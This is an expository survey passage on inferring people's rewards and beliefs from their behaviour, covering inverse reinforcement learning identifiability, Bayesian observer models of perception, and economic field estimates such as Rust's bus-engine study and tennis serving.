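Philosophers of language had already studied a similar problem. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker utters a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining. But it could mean that the sun is shining, if the speaker is always wrong about the weather. Davidson proposed a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter should assign meanings that make the speaker's beliefs mostly true by the interpreter's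 own standards.

In a 1974 essay with the same title, David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This rules out the planners that take the worst action, and the habit, since a man who wants nothing has no reason to do anything. It doesn't rule out a tailored reward, because if Karl wants to do each thing he does for its own sake, he has a reason for all of it. Lewis's version of charity deals with this case by requiring that Karl's beliefs and desires be roughly the ones we would have formed with his evidence and upbringing, since hardly anyone's upbringing would lead them to want exactly the movements they happen to make.

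Lewis's version also handles mistakes better than Davidson's. If Karl has read only faulty weather forecasts, the interpreter should expect him to have false beliefs about the weather. Lewis was confident that the right principles would leave no serious ambiguity, and wrote that finding two very different perfect interpretations would show that we had missed a principle. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems don't contradict him, because they leave charity out, but they show how much interpretation depends on it. Charity also brings in the interpreter's own standards, so two charitable observers who disagree about caffeine may disagree about whether the coffee drinker wants help.

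### Looking inside the agent

Lewis allowed his interpreter to use facts about Karl's brain as well as his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how such facts could help. Alice holds a full house and must call or fold. Only one hand of Bob's could beat hers, and it is very unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. As in the umbrella example, the same action fits either goal when paired with a suitable belief.

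If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the engineer knows what the variables mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might hold something else, and neurons have no names.

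Evidence about how a brain chooses actions can count strongly against the hypothesis that the agent acts from habit. If the brain compares the consequences of several actions before choosing one, a planner that ignores consequences describes it badly. Such evidence is weaker against the hypothesis that the agent minimises a reward with the opposite sign. An observer may find that the brain computes a number for each action and chooses the action with the highest number, but that action also has the lowest number when all the numbers are negated. To decide which set of numbers measures reward, the observer needs a further assumption that connects them with something else, such as pleasure or what the person says she wants.

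### Learning people's mistakes from tasks with known goals

An observer who already knew what someone wanted in a few tasks could study how they plan in those tasks and use that to infer what they want in others. A single known goal is enough to rule out a planner that always takes the worst action. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents that moved around grids with a few good and bad squares. One kind planned perfectly. Others planned too few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had noisy versions.

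The researchers trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning in 7,000 grids with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together without any known rewards. Each score in the table is the reward a perfect planner would collect by relying on the inferred rewards, as a share of the greatest possible reward, averaged over all the agents.

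| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent plans perfectly | 67% |
| Assume softmax choices | 80% |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

The method in the last row recovered almost nothing of what the agents wanted, yet it predicted their moves in new grids better than the other four methods did. For the agent that planned perfectly, it predicted 72 per cent of moves, against 64 per cent for the version with a near-perfect start. Good predictions therefore don't show that the observer has found the right reward function, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

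Shah and colleagues were cautious about the practical value of learning the planner, because the network was only an approximate planner. An exact planning program that assumed near-perfect agents scored 98 per cent on the perfect agent, compared with 87 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. But the case for learning is stronger in their full results, where the trained network averaged about 92 per cent over the six noisy agents and the exact program about 48 per cent.

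The method also assumes that an agent makes the same kind of mistake in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may rely on different rules of thumb in different areas of life. Someone must also supply the known goals. Researchers can look these up for simulated agents, but with people the observer must decide that their goals in these tasks are obvious. That is also a normative assumption, although a modest one for a simple task such as getting out of the rain.

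An observer can instead consider only a short list of possible planners. This can restore identification up to the ambiguities that remain even for rational agents, such as reward shaping, but only if the list includes the right planner. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer whose list includes impatience but not overoptimism about time may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night.

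If the observer knows the agent's planner, irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can go for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole if she does. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, but the observer can infer her preference from this only by already knowing that she is an optimist.

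### How far a wrong model misleads

No list of planners will describe people exactly, so it matters how much a small inaccuracy can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the behavioural model the observer assumes from the one the agent follows. They count the inferred reward function as correct if, for example, it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. By this standard, an observer who misjudges how random a softmax agent is can still infer a correct reward function, because the mistake changes the size of the rewards but not their ratios.

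Other errors can distort the inferred reward function far more. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the observer has the discount factor or the transition law even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be as large as about 0.5.

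The softmax rat shows how this can happen. Its true reward is 1 per step in chamber 2 and 0 in chamber 1, and its discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the observer assumes 0.91. The following reward function then fits the rat's presses:

| | "Stay" | "Switch" |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber 1 | 0 | −182 |
| Chamber 2 | 18.99 | 200.99 |

At a discount factor of 0.91, the large numbers in this reward function cancel and leave a mild preference for chamber 2. They don't quite cancel at 0.9, so an assistant that used the function with the rat's real discount factor would move the rat to chamber 1 and keep it there.

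The result describes the worst case, and this example needs a very odd reward function. If the observer instead assumes that the reward depends only on the chamber, the same mistake about the discount factor hardly matters: the observer infers that chamber 2 is worth 0.99 more per step than chamber 1, when the true difference is 1. Skalse and Abate suggest that restrictions like this on the reward might avoid the problem, but warn that the true reward must satisfy them.

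They also prove that small errors in the recorded policy can mislead the observer under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including softmax. Suppose one rat slightly prefers chamber 2 and another slightly prefers chamber 1. Both press each lever about half the time, so a tiny error in the record can make the observer infer the wrong preference for either rat. This is a serious problem for agents whose rewards barely affect their behaviour. It is less serious for a rat that goes to the better chamber 71 per cent of the time, because a small error in that figure would not reverse the inferred preference.

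### Two people with one goal and different beliefs

An agent with false beliefs has a planner that uses the wrong transition law. For example, the rat that mistakes each lever for the other behaves the same as a rat that has the same goal and understands the levers but takes the worst action. Lewis's principle of charity helps the observer choose between these explanations if the observer knows the rat's history. If someone swapped the levers' wiring a minute ago, a false belief is the obvious explanation.

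Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, found that a different kind of data can separate goals from beliefs without this knowledge. People compare pairs of short, unfinished sequences of situations and actions, such as two ways in which a robot might begin a task. In the proposed model, a person scores each sequence by

Σ r(s, a) + V(final situation),

where the sum adds up the rewards along the sequence and V is how much reward she expects afterwards. V depends on her beliefs and may be completely wrong.

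Suppose Ann and Ben both want a robot to reach a treasure quickly, so that each step has a reward of −1. The robot is on a row of squares, one step from the left edge and five from the treasure at the right edge. Ann knows that the left edge is a dead end. Ben thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears at the right edge, where the treasure is. They compare three sequences:

| Sequence | Ann's score | Ben's score |
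|---|---|---|
| Short: one step, ending at the left edge | −1 − 6 = −7 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Rightward: two steps towards the treasure | −2 − 3 = −5 | −2 − 3 = −5 |
| Roundabout: three steps, ending at the left edge | −3 − 6 = −9 | −3 − 1 = −4 |

If choices follow the softmax formula, Ann prefers the short sequence to the rightward one 12 per cent of the time, and Ben does so 95 per cent of the time. But both prefer the short sequence to the roundabout one 88 per cent of the time. The short and roundabout sequences end in the same place, so Ann's and Ben's expectations about what happens next cancel out, and only the penalty for the two extra steps affects the preference. The observer learns what they want from pairs that end in the same place, and uses the other pairs to learn what they expect.

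Marklund and Van Roy assume that some reward function represents how a person ranks complete futures, and that she ranks unfinished sequences by the futures she imagines following them. They also assume that where those imagined futures settle in the long run does not depend on where they start. Under these assumptions, they prove that if r and V fit all her comparisons, r ranks complete futures as she does, even if the futures she imagines are impossible. In a simulation, two people with the same goal disagreed about whether a robot could pass through the walls of a five-by-five grid. Fitting r and V to either person's choices recovered their shared reward function, but it took about 15,000 comparisons of short sequences to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards. Fewer comparisons were needed when all the sequences ended in the same place.

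Most earlier work left out V, using a simpler model popularized by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017. If a chess player who only wants to win prefers sequences in which she captures the queen, an observer who uses that model may conclude that she values capturing queens for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy's model can also mislead an observer. Ben might instead judge each move by how far he thinks it falls short of the best available move. He would then consider stepping off the left edge a perfect move. An observer using the model could fit all of Ben's comparisons exactly by setting V to zero and treating Ben's judgment of each move as its reward. A robot that maximized this reward would keep walking into the left wall. Because the fit is exact, the observer can't detect the mistake from Ben's comparisons and has to know from some other source how Ben judges unfinished sequences.

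## Laboratory experiments that vary the conditions of choice

In a laboratory, an experimenter can change how clearly a person sees something, keep everything else the same and repeat the test thousands of times. Psychologists who study perception have used this control to investigate what people expect to see and which errors they most want to avoid. Their data are often participants' estimates of simple quantities, such as the length of a line, the tilt of a bar or the time between two flashes.

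### The Bayesian observer

The standard model treats each estimate as a decision. The state is the true length of a line, say, and the act is the length that a person reports. She gets a noisy measurement of the line, combines it with her prior by Bayes' rule, and reports the length with the lowest expected loss. In the simplest case, which Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, set out, the prior and the noise are both bell curves. Her report is then a weighted average:

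report = w × measurement + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = γ² ÷ (γ² + σ²),

where γ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ that of the noise.

Suppose a woman expects lines of about 10 cm, with γ = 2 cm and σ = 1 cm. Then w is 0.8. If she sees a 15 cm line many times, her reports average 14 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.8 cm.

The experimenter can infer the subject's noise and prior from these reports. The slope of her average report against the true length is w. Dividing the spread of her reports by w gives the noise, 1 cm, and the noise and w together give the width of the prior. The prior's mean is 10 cm, the only length for which her average report is correct. Her loss remains unknown because her posterior is also a bell curve, so its mean, median and peak coincide, and any loss that grows with the size of the error leads to the same reports.

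Her hand may also be unsteady. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) includes this variability in its model. The variability can hide a difference between two people. Suppose a second woman has γ = 1 cm, σ = 0.5 cm and a hand that adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.69 cm. Her slope is 0.8 and her reports have a spread of 0.8 cm, the same as the first woman's. An experimenter could tell the two women apart by showing them the lines more briefly. If this doubles σ for both, both slopes fall to 0.5, but the first woman's reports now have a spread of 1 cm and the second's a spread of 0.85 cm.

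### The charge of telling just-so stories

Real priors need not be bell curves, and a modeller who can choose any prior and any loss can explain a great deal. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis compare such explanations to Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. One of their examples is a 2002 model by Yair Weiss and colleagues of why objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as cars do in fog. The model assumes a prior that favours slow speeds and has more influence when the measurement is poor. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Later experiments found that people often overestimate fast speeds at low contrast. Two other modellers replied that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit this result too.

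The loss function can be just as flexible. Football goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they nearly always jump early. One study concluded that jumping early is optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal if he stood still. Bowers and Davis find this explanation reasonable, but they point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers would have called them optimal at stopping goals. Matt Jones and Bradley Love had already complained in 2011 that it was often unclear what claims Bayesian models committed anyone to.

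In their reply, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) distinguish models from frameworks. Tests can refute a model with a stated prior and loss, but they can't refute a framework such as the Bayesian one or the germ theory of disease. Scientists judge frameworks by whether they keep producing useful models. Griffiths and colleagues also deny that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than neural networks or other rivals, and they cite work in which researchers first measured the relevant frequencies in the world and then derived the prior from them. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that, in practice, modellers still treat a good fit as evidence that people are optimal.

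The reply deals with falsifiability better than with identification. Knowing that neural networks are equally flexible doesn't help anyone work out what a person expects. Measuring the frequencies first does help, if people have learned them.

### What one level of noise reveals

Manning and colleagues accept that a Bayesian model can explain any bias if nothing constrains the shape of the prior. Their fitting method builds the prior from several bell curves, so it can take almost any shape, but fixes the noise and the loss. The noise must be unbiased, bell-shaped and equally wide for every stimulus, if necessary after a change of scale such as taking logarithms. The experimenter chooses the loss in advance. This choice matters more than it did for the woman judging lines, because with an irregular prior the mean of the posterior usually differs from its peak.

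Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, study the case where the experimenter fixes much less. The prior can be any smooth distribution, and the measurement can be any smooth increasing function F of the stimulus θ, plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. The loss is the size of the error raised to an unknown power p. The best report is the mean of the posterior when p = 2 and the median when p = 1, and it becomes the peak as p approaches 0.

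The function F, called the *encoding*, describes how finely a person registers different stimuli. Most people notice a small tilt in a vertical bar more easily than the same change in a diagonal one, because F is steeper near vertical. *Fisher information* measures this precision:

J(θ) = F′(θ)² ÷ σ².

Its square root is inversely proportional to the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect.

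An experimenter can recover J without knowing the prior or the loss. When noise is small, a larger measurement leads to a larger report whatever the prior and loss are, so two reports have the same order as the measurements behind them. Hahn and colleagues prove that, if the hand adds no noise, √J equals √(4π), or about 3.54, times the initial rate at which the probability of two reports being in the right order rises as the stimuli move apart. If reports of two bars one degree apart are in the right order 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for identical bars, that rate is about 0.11 per degree. √J is then about 3.54 × 0.11 = 0.39 per degree, equivalent to a measurement error of about 2.6 degrees.

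The prior has to come from the *bias*, the difference between the average report and the truth. When noise is small, the bias is approximately

bias(θ) = [(ln P(θ))′ − ((p + 2) ÷ 4) × (ln J(θ))′] ÷ J(θ),

where P is the prior and the dash stands for the slope. The first term pulls reports towards stimuli that the person expects. The second pushes them away from stimuli that she registers finely. If the experimenter knows p and J, the bias gives the slope of ln P everywhere, and therefore the prior. In simulations with squared error as the known loss, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shape of both the prior and the encoding. With a lot of noise, the encoding could still be recovered but the details of the prior washed out.

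If p is unknown, the bias no longer determines the prior. A person with prior P₁ and power p₁ has the same bias as one with power p₂ and the prior

P₂(θ) ∝ P₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁) ÷ 4).

For someone who reports the peak of the posterior, p counts as −1 in this formula, not as 0.

Changing the prior can shift a person's report just as changing the loss function can. Suppose a measurement suggests that a bar is slightly off vertical. The person distinguishes tilts less finely further from vertical, so her posterior has a longer tail on that side. Raising the power in the loss function penalises large errors more heavily, which moves her report towards the long tail. A stronger expectation that bars are vertical moves it back.

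Suppose that J is four times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones, and that a person who minimizes squared error considers both equally likely. The table shows the priors that the experimenter would infer if they assumed other loss functions.

| Assumed loss | p in the formula | Prior density of vertical bars, relative to diagonal ones |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the posterior | −1 | 0.35 |
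| Absolute error | 1 | 0.71 |
| Squared error (correct) | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth power | 4 | 2 |
| Eighth power | 8 | 8 |

All five rows fit equally well when noise is small, but in some the person expects vertical bars more often than diagonal ones, and in others less often. If J is the same for every stimulus, as it was for the woman judging lines, every power gives the same prior, although the power may remain unknown.

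### Why more noise helps

The formula for the bias is an approximation. The corrections to it are small when noise is small, and they depend on the prior and the loss differently than the formula does. With a single level of noise, an experimenter who has assumed the wrong power can usually account for the corrections by adjusting the prior a little more. A second level of noise would require a different prior, but the person has only one. Data from both levels therefore show that the power is wrong, much as data from a second environment can show that a reward function is wrong.

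Hahn and colleagues prove that, for almost every model of this kind, responses at two different, small levels of noise are enough to identify the encoding, the prior and the power. The experimenter needs to know only that the levels differ, for instance because one picture appears for less time. The theorem still holds if hand movements add symmetric noise to the responses or if the person sometimes guesses.

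In their simulations, spreading a fixed number of trials over several noise levels worked better than using them all at one. Going from one level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials. Even 40,000 trials at one level were not always enough to find the right power.

One widely used model is an exception, and the reason can be worked out exactly. Many judgements of size and duration follow *Weber's law*, which says that the smallest noticeable difference is a fixed proportion of the stimulus. A person who can just tell 1.1 seconds from 1 second can just tell 11 seconds from 10. The natural scale for such judgements is logarithmic. Suppose that the prior is *lognormal*, which means that it is a bell curve on this scale, with centre μ and standard deviation γ. Then

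ln(report) = w × measurement + (1 − w) × [μ + (p − 1) × γ² ÷ 2].

The power p appears only in the square brackets, together with μ. More noise lowers w, which changes the weight of the whole bracket, so varying the noise cannot show how much of the bracket comes from the prior and how much from the loss. For example, with γ = 0.2, someone who minimizes squared error and has a prior centred on 800 milliseconds gives exactly the same reports at every level of noise as someone who reports the peak of the posterior and has a prior centred on about 850 milliseconds.

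More noise can still separate a prior from other kinds of cost in the same setting. A person may slide a puck short of its target because she expects nearer targets or because she dislikes the effort. Straub and colleagues study costs that include effort and, according to Hahn and colleagues, found that combining two noise levels resolved part of the ambiguity. If the cost of effort grows with the square of the distance, it shortens every shot by the same proportion, say 10 per cent. When w is 0.5, a prior centred 19 per cent lower has the same effect. If she sees the target more clearly and w rises to 0.9, the cost of effort still shortens her shots by 10 per cent, but the lower prior shortens them by only 2 per cent.

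Hahn and colleagues suggest changing the prior to find the power p in the Weber's-law case. Participants could first practise on durations that are mostly either short or long, with few in between, until they expect two clusters. In a simulation, combining this change with four noise levels made the loss identifiable. Nobody has yet tried the method on people, and it works only if participants learn the new durations without changing how much they mind errors.

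### Tilted patterns and time intervals

Hahn and colleagues tested the theory on existing data. In an experiment by Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues, people saw a tilted striped pattern for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds and then reproduced its angle. Hahn and colleagues recovered an encoding of nearly the same shape from each exposure time, and it was most precise for vertical and horizontal patterns. It also matched the smallest differences that people could detect in another study and the frequency of different orientations in photographs. These results strongly support the claim that reports can reveal the encoding.

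They then compared how well different powers fitted the data, using log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data. With 2,000 trials at one exposure time, the gap between the best and worst powers was generally below 5. With the same number of trials split between two exposure times, the gap could exceed 20, at least when the two times produced very different amounts of noise. A gap of 5 means that one model makes the data about 150 times as probable as the other. But the remaining powers are closer to the best one in fit, and each model has a prior and an encoding that can bend at 180 points, so a small flaw in the fit may account for a gap of 5, though it is much less likely to account for a gap of 20.

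A high power, such as 8, and a nearly flat prior best fit all 9,936 trials combined. With a power of 8, an error of two degrees counts 256 times as much as an error of one degree. The nearly flat prior matches the experiment, which showed all orientations equally often. By the exchange formula, a researcher who assumed the usual squared error would have concluded that these people expected diagonal patterns more than vertical ones.

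The comparison between one and two exposure times is convincing because both used the same number of trials. The estimated power is less certain, because nobody knows the participants' true loss and the estimate assumes that a shorter exposure adds noise without changing what people expect or which errors they mind.

The time-interval data came from an experiment by Evan Remington and colleagues, in which people reproduced intervals by pressing a key. The fitted prior looked lognormal, and the fit was almost identical for every power, as the theory predicts. These data had only one noise level, so they can't show by themselves that the model is exceptional. Hahn and colleagues therefore simulated a version with four levels, and the power remained unidentified.

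### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers small noise, stimuli that vary along one dimension, and losses that are powers of the error. Any smooth symmetric loss is close to a power when errors are small, so the restriction to powers is mild. Losses that treat overestimates and underestimates differently remain an open problem. If people compare two stimuli instead of reporting one, and both comparisons are noisy, the same guarantee requires three noise levels.

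A more basic restriction is that an error of a given size must matter equally for every stimulus. Suppose a person minds errors about vertical patterns three times as much as other errors. Because probability and utility can be exchanged, she gives the same reports as someone who minds all errors equally but gives vertical patterns three times the prior weight. This holds at every level of noise, so varying the noise can't distinguish the two. The estimated prior therefore represents the person's beliefs only if she has no special stake in some of the stimuli, which is easier to accept for tilted stripes than for a radiologist judging the size of a tumour.

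"Almost every model" also has a technical meaning, which is that the exceptions occupy zero volume in a space where the prior and the encoding vary independently. In brains, the two may not be independent. A leading hypothesis is that the senses register common stimuli more finely, which would tie the encoding to what people have learned to expect. Such a tie need not make a model an exception, but the Weber's-law case shows that the exceptions can include a model psychologists routinely use.

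The theorem does not apply when there are only a few possible states, but similar ambiguities arise in that case. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, showed people 2, 5 or 10 red and blue balls and asked which of two jars the balls came from. In one condition, 20 per cent of the balls in the first jar were red, compared with 10 per cent in the second. By Bayes' rule, a red ball should count about 5.9 times as much in favour of the first jar as a blue ball counts against it.

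Suppose one person counts a red ball only three times as much as a blue one. Another weighs the balls correctly but starts 62 per cent confident that the second jar is the source, although the instructions say the jars are equally likely. If neither makes random errors, they give the same answer to every sample of 2, 5 or 10 balls. A sample of three balls with one red would distinguish them, because the first person would choose the first jar and the other would choose the second.

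Before collecting data, Eissa and colleagues checked their models on simulated answers. They dropped a model that left both the weight and the prior free, because they could not identify it, and compared models that left only one of them free. Even so, the evidence was strong for only 36 per cent of the people they classed as giving the balls the wrong weight and 32 per cent of those they classed as having a biased prior.

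### Explaining a detour

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied choices by people who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. They modelled temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) as much as the same reward today. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because today these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

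The agents in Evans and colleagues' study walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A *naive* agent does not foresee that she will change her mind. She sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The researchers' program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of many different combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error, given the route.

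On the naive route, the agent heads for the café but stops for doughnuts, which suggests that she prefers the café, but not by much. If she takes the longer route, she may be avoiding the doughnuts. But if the noodle shop is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. An experimenter could learn which explanation is right by telling her that the shop is closed and watching her next walk.

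Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two walks that suggested the agent liked the café, then saw one of the two routes. They knew that the agent was well informed. They rated explanations about temptation highest, ahead of a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

In the second experiment, 31 people explained the naive route and 40 the longer one in their own words. They had seen no earlier walks and had not been told that the agent was well informed. They now mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program gave the same three explanations the highest scores for each route. It scored temptation lower because that explanation works only if the agent's liking for the café falls within a narrow range. Both the people and the program interpreted the same route differently when they had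 different background information, as an interpreter who takes beliefs seriously should.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw three walks by one agent, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and once at the café, which the agent reached by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 59 per cent that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people thought so.

The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way for the judges' figure, which includes an even split. The figures also measure different things. If every judge had reasoned exactly like the program and named the likelier preference, all 50 would have named the café. However, the result counts against the simplest rule, that people prefer whatever they choose most often, because about half the judges rejected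 it. A version of the program without time inconsistency followed that rule and could explain the walk to the café only as noise.

Agreement with human judges shows that a program interprets behaviour as people do. If observers need normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, testing for this agreement is a way to find out which assumptions people share. But agreement doesn't show that the interpretation is correct. The agents in the grid were drawings with no real desires, so neither the judges' answers nor the program's could be checked for accuracy. Judges who share a mistaken theory of temptation would agree with a program that contains the same mistake.

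Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations, which is plausible for a walk past a doughnut shop. One of their priorities is to find a better standard than human judgement. An experiment to test whether a program correctly infers what someone wants would need real walkers whose tastes the researchers already knew from another source.

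## Estimates from field data

Economists who study everyday decisions usually have only a record of what people did, and can't repeat the situation with one thing changed. They often get around the ambiguity by assuming they know either a person's beliefs or her utilities, and then inferring the other from her choices.

### A bus manager's costs

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, took the decision-maker's beliefs as known. He studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher decided whether to keep each bus's engine or install a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine cost thousands of dollars, but keeping an old one risked higher running costs and breakdowns. Rust had monthly odometer readings and repair records from 1974 to 1985, and based his estimates on 8,156 monthly observations of 104 buses.

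Rust divided odometer mileage into steps of 5,000 miles and found that newer buses stayed on the same step in 30 per cent of months, moved up one step in 69 per cent and moved up two steps in 1 per cent. He assumed that Zurcher expected the same frequencies, an assumption known as rational expectations. Mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300, too widely for any fixed cut-off, so Rust used the softmax model, in which the private shocks might be a driver's report or a free service bay. A computer then tried different values for the cost of a replacement and for how fast running costs rise with mileage. It worked out the best policy for each pair of values, and Rust kept the pair that made Zurcher's actual decisions most probable.

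Rust's estimates explained why Zurcher replaced the engines of newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of an older group, even though a new engine cost more for the newer buses ($9,499 versus $7,513). According to Rust, Zurcher thought that monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses (Rust's tabulated estimates give $3.91) but by only $1.70 on the older ones. Choices alone gave these costs only in units of the unobserved shocks, so Rust used the actual price of an engine to convert them to dollars.

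A simplified case shows how much rests on rational expectations. Suppose that Zurcher replaces every engine at the same mileage y, that a replacement costs R, that a bus covers m miles a month, and that its monthly running cost rises by c for each mile on the engine. An engine then costs Rm/y + cy/2 a month, averaged over its life, and this is lowest when

y² = 2Rm ÷ c.

If R is $10,000, m is 4,000 miles a month and he replaces engines at 200,000 miles, then c is $10 a month per 5,000 miles. But if he wrongly believes that his buses cover 8,000 miles a month, replacing engines at the same mileage implies that he puts c at $20. An observer who took m from the odometers would infer that he puts it at $10, half the actual figure.

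Zurcher had worked in bus maintenance for over 20 years, and Rust argued that this had given him plenty of time to learn, which makes the assumption about mileage easy to accept. However, the running costs also depend on how likely Zurcher thought a breakdown was, because the expected cost of a breakdown is its probability multiplied by the cost of towing, repairs and lost goodwill. Rust had no records of breakdowns, so he could estimate only total running costs. As in the umbrella example, these estimates cannot separate how likely Zurcher thought breakdowns were from how much he disliked them.

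Zurcher's patience was also hard to establish. With a discount factor of 0, he would care only about the current month, and his decisions would imply monthly running costs that rise by about $126 per 5,000 miles on the newer buses. Rust rejected this as implausible. But if running costs can depend on mileage in any way, discount factors of 0 and 0.9999 fit the data equally well. Abbring and Daljord (2020), whom Rawat and Rust cite, showed that certain restrictions on rewards can identify the discount factor under rational expectations.

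Few buses passed 300,000 miles with the same engine, so two formulas for running costs fitted almost equally well despite their different predictions beyond that point. One implied that Zurcher would replace engines much more often, and the other implied that he would do so less often. To choose between them, Rust asked Zurcher, who picked the curves on which the chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 per cent a month.

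### What tennis servers believe

In professional tennis the server's goal seems obvious, so economists can try to infer the server's beliefs. Servers vary the direction of their serves so that receivers can't predict it. If one direction won more often than another, a server could gain by using it more, until the receiver adjusted. In equilibrium, therefore, every direction a server uses should give the same chance of winning. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves from 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates fit this prediction closely, and women's somewhat less well.

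Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, instead rejected equal win rates across serve directions for most of the elite players they studied. They used the Match Charting Project's shot-by-shot records of professional matches. Unlike an influential earlier study, they counted serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction. They also let the result of a serve depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two first serves, because a player may serve better to a spot he has just hit, or return better from it. They say that allowing for this "muscle memory" is the key to their strong rejections.

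Anderson and colleagues used the estimated results of each kind of serve to compute the best direction at every stage of a game. Rafael Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and they calculated that he could have won 91.5 per cent. The gain can be large because small advantages on each point add up over a game. A server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins 62.3 per cent of games instead of 50. But the calculation for Nadal assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, and choosing the best of several uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the gain. The researchers repeated the calculation with many other values consistent with the data and still found significant gains.

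To explain why such good players serve badly, Anderson and colleagues tried three goals: winning the game, winning the current point, and winning on the current serve without considering a second. For each goal, they looked for beliefs about the results of serves that would make the player's actual choices sensible. The goal of winning the point usually fitted best. They nearly always rejected the goal of winning the game, because it required the server to be too pessimistic compared with his actual results. Assuming the player wanted to win the point, they attributed the remaining errors mainly to false beliefs. A player who pursued that goal with accurate beliefs would do almost as well as one who planned the whole game. Rawat and Rust, however, cite the study as a case in which the reward is known, with 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

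Even when the server's goal is known, his choices leave much about his beliefs undetermined. In any one situation, the observer can estimate only two independent probabilities from his choice among three directions, while his beliefs involve six, since for each direction he has a belief about the chance that the serve lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. If he cares only about the current serve, believing these chances are 60 and 75 per cent is equivalent to believing they are 90 and 50 per cent, because both give him a 45 per cent chance of winning the point. Anderson and colleagues had to restrict how beliefs could vary with the score and with earlier serves, since they typically had only 100 to 200 service games for each pair of players. They also assumed that the results of serves followed a stable pattern from match to match. The records don't include speed, spin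 or where the receiver stood.

The inferred beliefs would also be wrong if servers wanted something besides winning. Suppose a tired player knows that a serve to the body wins 64 per cent of points and a wide serve 66 per cent. If the body serve saves effort worth two percentage points to him, he is indifferent between them. An observer who assumes that he only wants to win will conclude that he overrates the body serve by two percentage points. A player who enjoys hitting aces could seem too optimistic about risky serves.

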